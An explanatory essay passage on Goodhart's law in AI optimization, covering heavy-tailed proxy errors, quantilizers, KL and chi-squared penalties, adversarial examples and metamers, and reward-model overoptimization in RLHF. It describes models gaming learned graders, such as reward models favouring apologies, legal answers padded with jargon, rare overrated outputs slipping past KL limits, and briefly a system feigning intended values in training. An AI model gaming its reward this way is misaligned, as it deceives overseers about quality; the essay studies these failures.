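In the main example of the strong form, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average true value rises, then drops sharply back to 0.5. During the drop, true value and score are negatively correlated among the selected options. With the 1/x³ error and a threshold of 10, options worth 0 that pass score 15 on average, while those worth 1 score 14.5. Worse options need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it.

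In this setting, a high initial correlation provides little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can do harm, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Those figures don't apply to other distributions. When true values also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, the harm in one calculation began only when selecting about the top one in 4 million options. With an exponentially distributed error, true value stopped rising at about 99% of its maximum and stayed there. The score no longer helped in choosing among the top options, but they were all good.

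### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of an expert judging research proposals, whose ordinary mistakes may look like random noise. But a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would break the usual link between rating and quality. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in real life and consider extremal Goodhart more important overall.

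Selecting for high scores can never make the expected true value worse than average if the error is independent of the true value, but it can if the two are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two cases of dependence. In one, true value and error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error. Dependence then changes only how fast the true value improves as selection gets stronger. The paper calls this case benign because the true value of the top options keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and true value among them falls to zero.

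In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the true value is low. True values average 1 and can't go below 0. In one version, options with an error above 10 have an average true value of 0.01, and as selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options approaches 0, the worst possible value. A somewhat thinner tail makes this happen faster, because a large error then requires an even lower true value.

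Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a standard deviation of 1 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the chosen option grows without limit. Removing the error from every option worth more than 1 or less than −1 makes the scores more accurate, but strict selection then gives much worse results. The highest scores go to options worth between −1 and 1, because only their scores still contain error. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0, but it approaches 1. In either case, stricter selection eventually stops helping.

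El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed the worst case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value. An evaluator who checked only those two statistics would find nothing wrong. But the tail of the error gets thicker as the true value falls, so extreme scores come mostly from terrible options, and the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

### What follows from not knowing the error

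Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these theorems to argue for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. They claim that there is always a gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does, because nobody can write the intention down exactly and because data, computing power and model size are limited. Whether optimization makes the gap harmful depends on the tails of the error and of the true value. Developers can't find out what these tails are, because they can't express the true goal mathematically.

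Maier and colleagues argue that developers avoid the strong form of Goodhart's law only if the error has a thinner tail than the true value. They think this is unlikely for a general-purpose system because the proxy leaves many things unspecified, and the error can grow in any of them. They therefore call the strong form a "plausible default". They conclude that a limit is necessary because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

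The theorems don't show that optimization is harmful by default when the tails are unknown. Not knowing the tails is a good reason not to assume that optimization is safe, but it isn't evidence that the tails are heavy. The condition Maier and colleagues set is also stricter than it needs to be. A normal error with a standard deviation of 10 has a much thicker tail than a standard normal true value, yet if the two are independent, more selection always raises the expected true value. Many sources of error don't imply a heavy tail either, because the sum of many small independent errors is usually close to normal.

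The case for limiting selection depends on the chance of results far worse than average. Suppose someone thinks the two kinds of error in the table above are equally likely. Keeping the top 10% gives an expected true value of 1.3 with either kind. Keeping only the top one in a million gives 3.7 or 0.03, depending on the kind of error, for an average of about 1.9, so this person should select more strictly. They would have reason to stop only if they thought strict selection might lead to terrible plans, which requires an error that depends on the true value. There are good reasons to expect that kind of error, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes that compete for resources, but the theorems about independent errors don't provide one.

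Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from the true value function but knows nothing about how. The agent therefore treats every possible error w as equally likely as its opposite, −w. These errors cancel on average, so a plan's expected true value equals its score, and the agent does best to maximize the proxy without restraint.

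Armstrong doesn't recommend maximizing the proxy, because people nearly always know more about its error. Suppose a factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes, and the true value is the number of working nails. If the error were reversed, the true value would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. When people invoke Goodhart's law, they usually mean that maximizing the proxy would do harm, and an agent can use this information.

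For example, suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a modest plan scores 6 and an extreme plan scores 10. The agent thinks the extreme plan's score is equally likely to be 20 points too low or 20 points too high. The plan is then worth either 30 or −10, which averages 10, so the agent chooses it. If people tell the agent that the highest-scoring plan is worse than doing nothing, the agent rules out 30 and chooses the modest plan instead.

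A commenter pointed out that this may achieve very little. If the agent's beliefs about different plans are unconnected, it can rule out the extreme plan and then pick an equally bad one that scores 9.9. To avoid this, it needs to know something about which plans share an error. Armstrong agreed that one fact isn't enough to find the true value function and hoped to add more of what people know.

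For Armstrong's agent and in the normal case, a higher score means a higher expected true value, so choosing the top score makes sense even though the score is unreliable. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score can mean a lower expected true value than a moderately high one.

### Quantilizers

People who don't know the form of the error can still limit how far an optimizer moves from options they trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer might choose a strategy that crashes the market. A quantilizer would pick at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the strategies human traders use.

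No strategy becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm, like average error, can be at most 1/q times as large. Suppose one human strategy in 100,000 would cause a crash costing $10 billion, so the expected harm is $100,000. With q at 1%, the chance of a crash is at most one in 1,000 and the expected harm is at most $10 million. These limits hold even if every strategy that would cause a crash is in the top 1%.

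When the proxy is good, quantilizing gives a lower true value than picking the top-scoring option. If value and error are both standard normal, picking at random from the top 1% (q = 1%) gives an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for picking the highest scorer out of a million. Lowering q to 0.1% raises the average to 2.4 but allows up to 1,000 times the trusted distribution's harm instead of 100 times. Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy score of any method that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization*, an article on LessWrong, explains this result.

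The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one human strategy in 50 caused a crash, a quantilizer with q at 1% could cause one every time. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Three choices in a row at 1% can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination of actions.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit the pressure with a KL penalty. They train the model to maximize

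E[u′] − β × D(P‖Q),

where Q is the distribution of answers before this training, P is the distribution after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, the expected true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. When value and error are both standard normal, a model that maximizes the score within a divergence limit of d nats raises the average true value by √d, so a limit of 1 nat allows a gain of 1 and a limit of 9 nats allows a gain of 3. At 4.6 nats, the divergence of a quantilizer with q at 1%, the gain is 2.1, compared with 1.9 for the quantilizer. But the KL penalty doesn't limit how much likelier any single answer can become.

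This is why limiting divergence from Q can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed under Q, a model can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer.

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 normally occur once in a billion answers. If the model raises their frequency to 1%, its average score increases by about 15, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the frequency of scores above 1,000,000 to 0.001%, the average again increases by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all answers are the same as before, so if the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. If the true value is normally distributed, a divergence that small can move its average by at most about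 0.02 standard deviations.

The theorem shows that such models exist and score well, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed penalty, both the score and the divergence would more likely keep growing, which might allow the true value to grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed, since a model can then raise its score by making its rare overrated answers more extreme.

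Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. One medium-sized model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 machine-written answers scores that were roughly normally distributed. The highest-scoring text they found in a search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But other researchers have found that quality falls when language models are trained hard against such reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are not independent.

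Developers could rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the scores, but this can introduce a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, suppose a stock-trading AI gets no extra credit or blame beyond a certain profit or loss. It then has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a loss that just reaches the limit.

Another option is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios and so grows sharply when any answer becomes far more common. In the example above, moving from scores over 1,000 to scores over a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but increases the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A limit on the chi-squared divergence would exclude both models. Kwa notes that such a limit is probably useful only if the original model is already capable, because the new model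 can't do anything the original would almost never do.

### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward falls. Its experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids that an AI has to cross, and gave the AI a proxy reward that blended the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

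They explain this geometrically. The available policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. An optimizer moves in the proxy reward's direction until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall in a direction that still raises the proxy reward. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may start to lower the true reward.

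The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward is at most 30° away from it, so that sin θ is 0.5. If a wall forces the optimizer to move 50° away from north, the gain is cos 50°, or 0.64, of the maximum. The optimizer continues, because even in the worst case the true reward is 80° from its path and still increases slightly. If the next wall forces it to move 70° away from north, the gain is 0.34 of the maximum and it stops, because the true reward could now be 100° from its path and falling.

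The rule prevented the fall in every test. But it stops as soon as any reward function within the allowed angle would decrease, even if the true one would still increase. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Developers also have to know θ. If they set it too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

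## Searching for the most face-like image

Pictures are a convenient test of how a learned concept holds up under optimization, because anyone can judge the result by looking. In 2022, a dispute about machine-made faces raised the question of whether the test should use typical pictures or the ones that score highest.

### Noses and boredom

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) objects to Yudkowsky's example of a mind with all of human value except boredom. Grace argues that the example shows value disappearing when one component goes to zero, which implies little about smaller errors. She points out that networks that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses, though human faces could equally be called fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. When she looked at a website that generates faces, she found almost none that were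 clearly abnormal. She had once seen a face of neon green goo, but she expected developers could make such failures very rare.

She compared a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory to a person who leaves out boredom when trying to write down human values from memory. She guessed that writing down values this way was closer to the plan in 2009. If an AI learned her values as well as networks have learned faces, she thought it might carry them out better than she does.

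Grace also argued that people's values differ, so a range of values is acceptable. A future shaped by an AI with values in that range would be no worse for her than one shaped by some other person. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

Later evidence supports her about faces. *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces* (Ramaswamy and Chockler, 2026) reports that people are generally poor at telling synthetic faces from real ones. But the generators still don't match real photographs exactly. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers, networks that sort images into categories, can easily tell generated images from real ones. This mismatch is harmless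 if the aim is to make pictures that look right to people.

### The highest-scoring face

Nate Soares of MIRI replied on Twitter that Grace should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that asking it for the most face-like thing possible won't produce something that looks much like a human face.

A critic thought this was confused. A face generator starts with a list of random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and turns it into a picture. The most probable list is all zeros, and when the critic gave that list to a well-known generator, StyleGAN2, the result was a perfectly normal face. Another commenter pointed out that the most probable list doesn't necessarily give the most probable picture, because the generator packs some pictures closely together and spreads others out. For a generator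 g that can run in reverse, with x = g(z),

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The second term can move the peak away from zero. The commenter expected an ordinary face there too, but wanted someone to check.

Soares's defenders answered that the right image to look for is the one that scores highest on a network that judges whether something is a face, rather than the most probable image. An AI that chooses plans by their value also needs a score to compare them. Similarly, someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality. The most probable essay would be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word over and over.

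StyleGAN2's generator learned to make pictures with the help of such a judge, a second network called the discriminator that learned to tell them from real photographs. One defender predicted that the faces would become strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. An AI's behavior could likewise become strange if it kept learning from a model of human approval after people stopped supplying new judgments.

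### Sampling and maximizing

The two sides were describing different operations. A generator samples, so it produces each kind of face about as often as that kind occurs in its training data. A maximizer searches for the image x with the highest score s(x), however rare that image is.

The two operations are also ends of a scale. Many image generators let a classifier steer them, which amounts roughly to choosing images with probability proportional to

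Q(x) × e^(w·s(x)),

where Q is the generator's usual distribution and w is the weight on the score. If s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x shows a face, then w = 1 gives the ordinary distribution of face pictures, by Bayes' rule. This is the formula of the Boltzmann optimizer in the railway example, so the process approaches pure maximization as w increases. It is also the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength β, with w = 1/β.

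Suppose 1% of a generator's usual images are faces with a score of 10, and one image in 10^30 is a patch of noise with a score of 60. At w = 1, a face is still about 2 million times as likely as the noise. At w = 1.5, the noise is about 37,000 times as likely as a face. As at the railway junction, someone who saw only the good results at low settings would have no reason to expect the failure.

A defender of Soares's test said that low weights work by giving up quality for typicality, which sacrifices little quality with faces because a typical face is a good one. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. He thought that most good futures would look strange to us too, and that an AI that stayed close to the familiar therefore could not reach them.

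The critic replied that a planning system could learn from simulated futures, so it wouldn't have to copy what people have already done, and that developers could keep retraining the judge as the generator improved. He expected a different failure, in which a weak judge accepts a realistic picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy person. But he also mentioned that existing planners of this type produce higher-scoring but less realistic plans when the score is given more weight, which is the trade-off the defender described.

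### Adversarial examples

To train a classifier, developers calculate how each of its internal settings affects its errors, then adjust the settings. To optimize an image, they keep the classifier fixed and calculate how each pixel affects the score for "face". They then repeat the step

x ← x + η ∇s(x),

where ∇s(x) lists the effect of every pixel value and η is the step size.

Very small changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the score because there are so many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range would change the score by 0.01, and each may move by only 1% of its range. If every number moves in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is about 15. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is about 0.04. A person would hardly notice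 either pattern, but the first changes the score almost 400 times as much.

An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to people but gets a very different response from a network, such as a photograph of a bird that a classifier labels a bicycle. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on what such examples mean for alignment, discusses two explanations for them.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks learn faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what is in a photograph. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as birds altered to look like bicycles to another network, and it did well on ordinary photographs. If they are right, these errors come from a concept of "bicycle" that works on ordinary photographs but also includes things people would never call bicycles, rather than from random noise in the score.

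Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler problem with two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on a million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 10 million test points. But its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would misclassify a tiny fraction of the points on the spheres, and an optimizer could have found them.

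A search that starts from random pixels instead of a photograph usually ends in noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, explain this using CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text. CLIP turns each picture's 150,528 numbers into 512, so a huge number of different pictures get nearly the same description. Some of these pictures show what the text describes, while others look like static. Plain optimization typically finds static, even when the picture matches the text almost perfectly according to CLIP.

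### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured how much the differences that don't affect a network matter to people. They recorded a network's activity at one stage as it processed a natural photograph. Then they started from noise and changed the image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The result is a metamer, an image physically different from the photograph but equivalent to it for that stage of the network and every later one.

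The researchers made metamers for ten vision networks and asked about 20 people in each experiment to sort them into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early stages but did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, which the networks still classified correctly. The results were similar for vision networks trained without labels and for two speech networks, where listeners picked the word they heard from 793 possibilities.

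A metamer doesn't have to score higher than the original photograph. If an AI's concept of "dog" came from a late stage of such a network, the AI would be indifferent between a dog and a certain patch of static. It would produce whichever was easier, which would probably be the static.

The mismatch seems to come largely from peculiarities of each network, since people recognized a network's metamers more often when other networks recognized them too. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of features from many networks and found that those shared across networks were the most similar to activity in the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared features had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

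The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts the shared features. However, an optimizer aimed at one network can exploit any feature in it, including those that people and other networks lack. Matching several networks at once helps. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), metamers from late stages of single networks were unrecognizable, but a search that switched between networks every few steps could produce natural-looking, recognizable images.

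The search method also affects how recognizable the images are. Feather and colleagues' metamers were hard to recognize however the team adjusted its gradient-based search. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to look for images that a network's late layers treat as equivalent. Other networks recognized these images far more often than standard metamers, even though the images differed more from the original photographs. So some matching images are more recognizable than others, and a search can be biased towards them, though this is less reassuring if an AI chooses its own search method.

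### Faces that make networks disagree

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. Some had learned to identify people, for example, and another to work out the shape, pose and lighting behind a picture. Each network predicted how different two faces would look, and the team searched for sets of face pairs that made the six networks' predictions as different as possible. When two networks rank the same pairs in different orders, at least one ranking must differ from people's.

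The researchers also used random pairs for comparison. They took both kinds of pairs from three sources: simple computer-made faces seen from the front, the same kind of faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3. In total, 864 people arranged pairs by how different the two faces looked.

All six networks predicted human judgments about equally well on random pairs of front-facing faces, but two did significantly worse than the other four on the optimized pairs. With varied poses, the gap between one pair of networks grew from 0.07 to 0.31 in transformed correlation. No network did best on every test, and none reached the highest accuracy possible given how consistent the human judgments were.

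This test is milder than Soares's because every image came from a face generator, so the search could only produce faces. Even so, networks that were indistinguishable on random samples differed in how well they matched people on the optimized pairs. These pairs mostly enlarged differences between networks without changing which ones did best. Someone choosing between these networks using random faces would usually have chosen well but underestimated their errors.

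Guo and colleagues chose not to train their networks on human similarity judgments, though they note that such training can make networks match people much better. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) aim to bring machine representations closer to human ones. Better agreement on ordinary images would lower the average error. To find out whether it also lowers the largest errors, researchers would have to optimize images against the retrained network and show them to people.

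### Training on the worst cases

Adversarial training includes the search for errors in the training itself. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated it as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's settings, x for an image with the correct label y, and L for the network's error. The inner step finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the error most. The outer step adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly. This training aims to reduce the largest error within distance ε of the training images, instead of the average error.

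*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Madry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained this way on handwritten digits. The attacks had little effect until the changes to the image were large enough to look meaningful. For example, the search turned a 9 into a 4 or a 7 by deleting part of its loop, which would also change how a person read it.

Guy Gaziv and colleagues did something similar with photographs. They trained networks to resist changes of up to size 10, then attacked them with changes of up to size 30. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and a change of 30 spread evenly across a picture alters each pixel value by about 8% of its range. The altered pictures, shown for up to 0.8 seconds, changed what people said they saw, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The networks had become similar enough to human vision that an attack on them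 also worked on people.

Feather and colleagues found that metamers became easier to recognize after every version of adversarial training they tried, while training on random changes didn't give the same benefit. But metamers from late stages were still harder to recognize than natural images. A network's resistance to attack also didn't reliably predict how well people recognized its metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This makes sense because adversarial examples test whether a network responds to changes that people ignore, while metamers test whether it misses changes that people notice.

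Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how far such training can go. In 2018, Yudkowsky expected networks to keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and doubted any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay cites Gaziv and colleagues' result as a sign that Christiano may be right.

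That result is encouraging for images, but adversarial training requires developers to limit what the attacker may do and to know the correct answer for every altered case. With photographs, they can assume that a slightly altered bird is still a bird. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent system searching over possible futures has no such limit, and that nobody has correct answers for futures very unlike our own.

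### Recognizable images from direct optimization

Fort and Whitaker came closest to passing Soares's test. Without using an image generator, they maximized CLIP's score for how well an image matched a phrase such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The results were recognizable pictures of volcanoes, cities and flags, though they judged the pictures by eye and didn't run a study with other people.

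Their main change was to build each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and to optimize all the layers at once. A value in a coarse layer affects thousands of pixels, so changes that help across a wide area add up faster than fine static does. At each step they also made 32 copies of the image, shifted each at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, added noise, and averaged the results over the copies and three versions of CLIP.

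Optimizing the pixels directly produced static. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three networks, but not the layers, produced some structure but not a coherent picture. Natural-looking images required both the layers and these additions. A single version of CLIP was usually enough, although some versions worked badly for no obvious reason.

The shifts, added noise, adversarial training and use of several networks all change the score, while the layers change only the search. Because of the shifts and noise, a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place scores badly, however hard anyone searches for it. But the finest layer can still represent any image, including static, so nothing in the method prevents a longer or cleverer search from finding static with a higher score. Fort and Whitaker ran their search for just 100 steps.

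Feather and colleagues had also tried restricting the search to favor smooth images. This made metamers easier to recognize, but adversarial training helped more.

CLIP also gives a high score to an image with the right words written on it. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted part of the image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They made similar corrections for pictures that looked like several images on top of each other. They could make these corrections because they saw what was wrong and knew what they wanted instead. Mistakes such as a volcano with a caption were also harmless, and they could discard the image and try again.

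### From faces to values

Grace's analogy is good evidence against the prediction that a system trained on plentiful data will omit a major part of human value, as someone writing a list of values might. But the faces she relied on were ordinary samples, so they mostly show that the average error is small. They don't show what would happen if an AI used its learned concept of value to choose the highest-scoring plan.

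The failure of a maximized image doesn't show that a network lacks the human concept either, because human vision might fail the same test. Face cells, neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, also respond to things such as a leather belt with holes that resemble eyes. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that this response comes mainly from individual parts and doesn't require a face-like arrangement. One commenter in the dispute expected an image optimized for a particular person's face-detecting circuits to look horrible. A concept can also work well for someone who never maximizes it. Another commenter said that people don't choose friends by looking for whatever most strongly activates their idea of a friend.

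Another participant noted a difference between faces and values that counts against Grace's argument. People are almost perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face, so a picture that looks exactly like a face to everyone can't be made a better picture of one. But a plan can look wonderful to everyone and still be terrible, because its worst effects may be hidden or hard to understand. Human judgment of a plan is therefore only a proxy for its true value, like the ratings in Wentworth's plan.

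This also limits what developers can borrow from adversarial training. They would have to search for strange plans that score highly and ask people how good those plans really are, and people's answers are likely to become less reliable as the plans get stranger.

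## Training language models against a learned model of human approval

Developers already optimize language models for human approval on a large scale. They ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second network rates highly. Researchers have measured how answer quality changes as this training continues.

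### From comparisons to a target

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second network is the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number. If r(a) and r(b) are its scores for two answers to the same question, developers usually assume that

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as closely as possible.

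A language model produces far more answers during training than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead. Developers can use the scores for best-of-n sampling or for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A reward model is a learned concept of what people approve of. It learns only what helps predict people's choices, so it reflects whether an answer is true or useful only as far as the raters noticed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score answers highly when they contained apologies. This model may rank ordinary answers well enough, but a language model trained on its scores can get higher ones by apologizing for everything.

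### A large reward model in place of people

To find out when a reward model stops being a good guide, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each one.

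The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the true score with two formulas. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score over the original model. The coefficient α determines how fast the gain grows at first, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

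For best-of-n, the gain is highest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is about 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and peaks at 1 for the best of about 150. It then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, and reaches zero only at about 24 million. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to about 24 million answers. The decline is also gradual with reinforcement learning, where the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

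Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it only slows improvement.

As proxies grew larger, β shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, while in reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so the true score peaked higher and later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't.

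A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, both tiny by today's standards. Penalizing KL divergence during training worked no better than stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

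One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, one proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. But out of 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored that higher than the sponge. So the gold model also has errors. They say the experiment's main limitation is that it measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out the gap between a reward model and what people want.

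### Other kinds of grader

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ones written by people. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. The problem can therefore arise without a separate reward model, when the learned concept of approval exists only inside the language model that developers are optimizing.

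Other developers have an AI judge grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions improved on a separate, harder test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600 its score had fallen, while the judge's grades kept rising to 72%. The score of a model trained on science questions fell 22 points from its peak. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric during training, so the model can't adapt to a fixed set of criteria.

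The damage can also begin almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

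Optimization does not always produce an early peak. Moderate optimization improved the answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in the legal case the proxy had almost no correlation with accuracy, so there was little to gain before the loss began.

### Too little data

A reward model can be wrong because it was trained on too few comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra comparisons help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score each proxy could reach on new questions when choosing from up to 8,192 answers.

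The peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95% when random noise reversed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted far worse.

They also proved a limit on the possible gain:

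gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question. If p is 1% and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 4.2, and with 150 million it is only 5.5. Optimizing beyond about log(pM) nats is pointless at best, because the data can't support any further gain.

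The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. The trained proxies could generalize between similar answers, as real reward models can, and their results still followed the predicted curve. This suggests that the assumption does not make the limit too pessimistic. If the curve extends to human values, developers can safely optimize harder as they collect more data, but each further improvement requires far more data than the last. An AI meant to find futures much better than any people have seen would need a great many comparisons.

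The quality of the answers people compare may matter as much as the number of comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the results of training depend mainly on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, since optimization favours those. If so, comparisons between excellent answers could be more useful than the same number between ordinary ones.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Suppose they divide the distance d into k equal steps and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives

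R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

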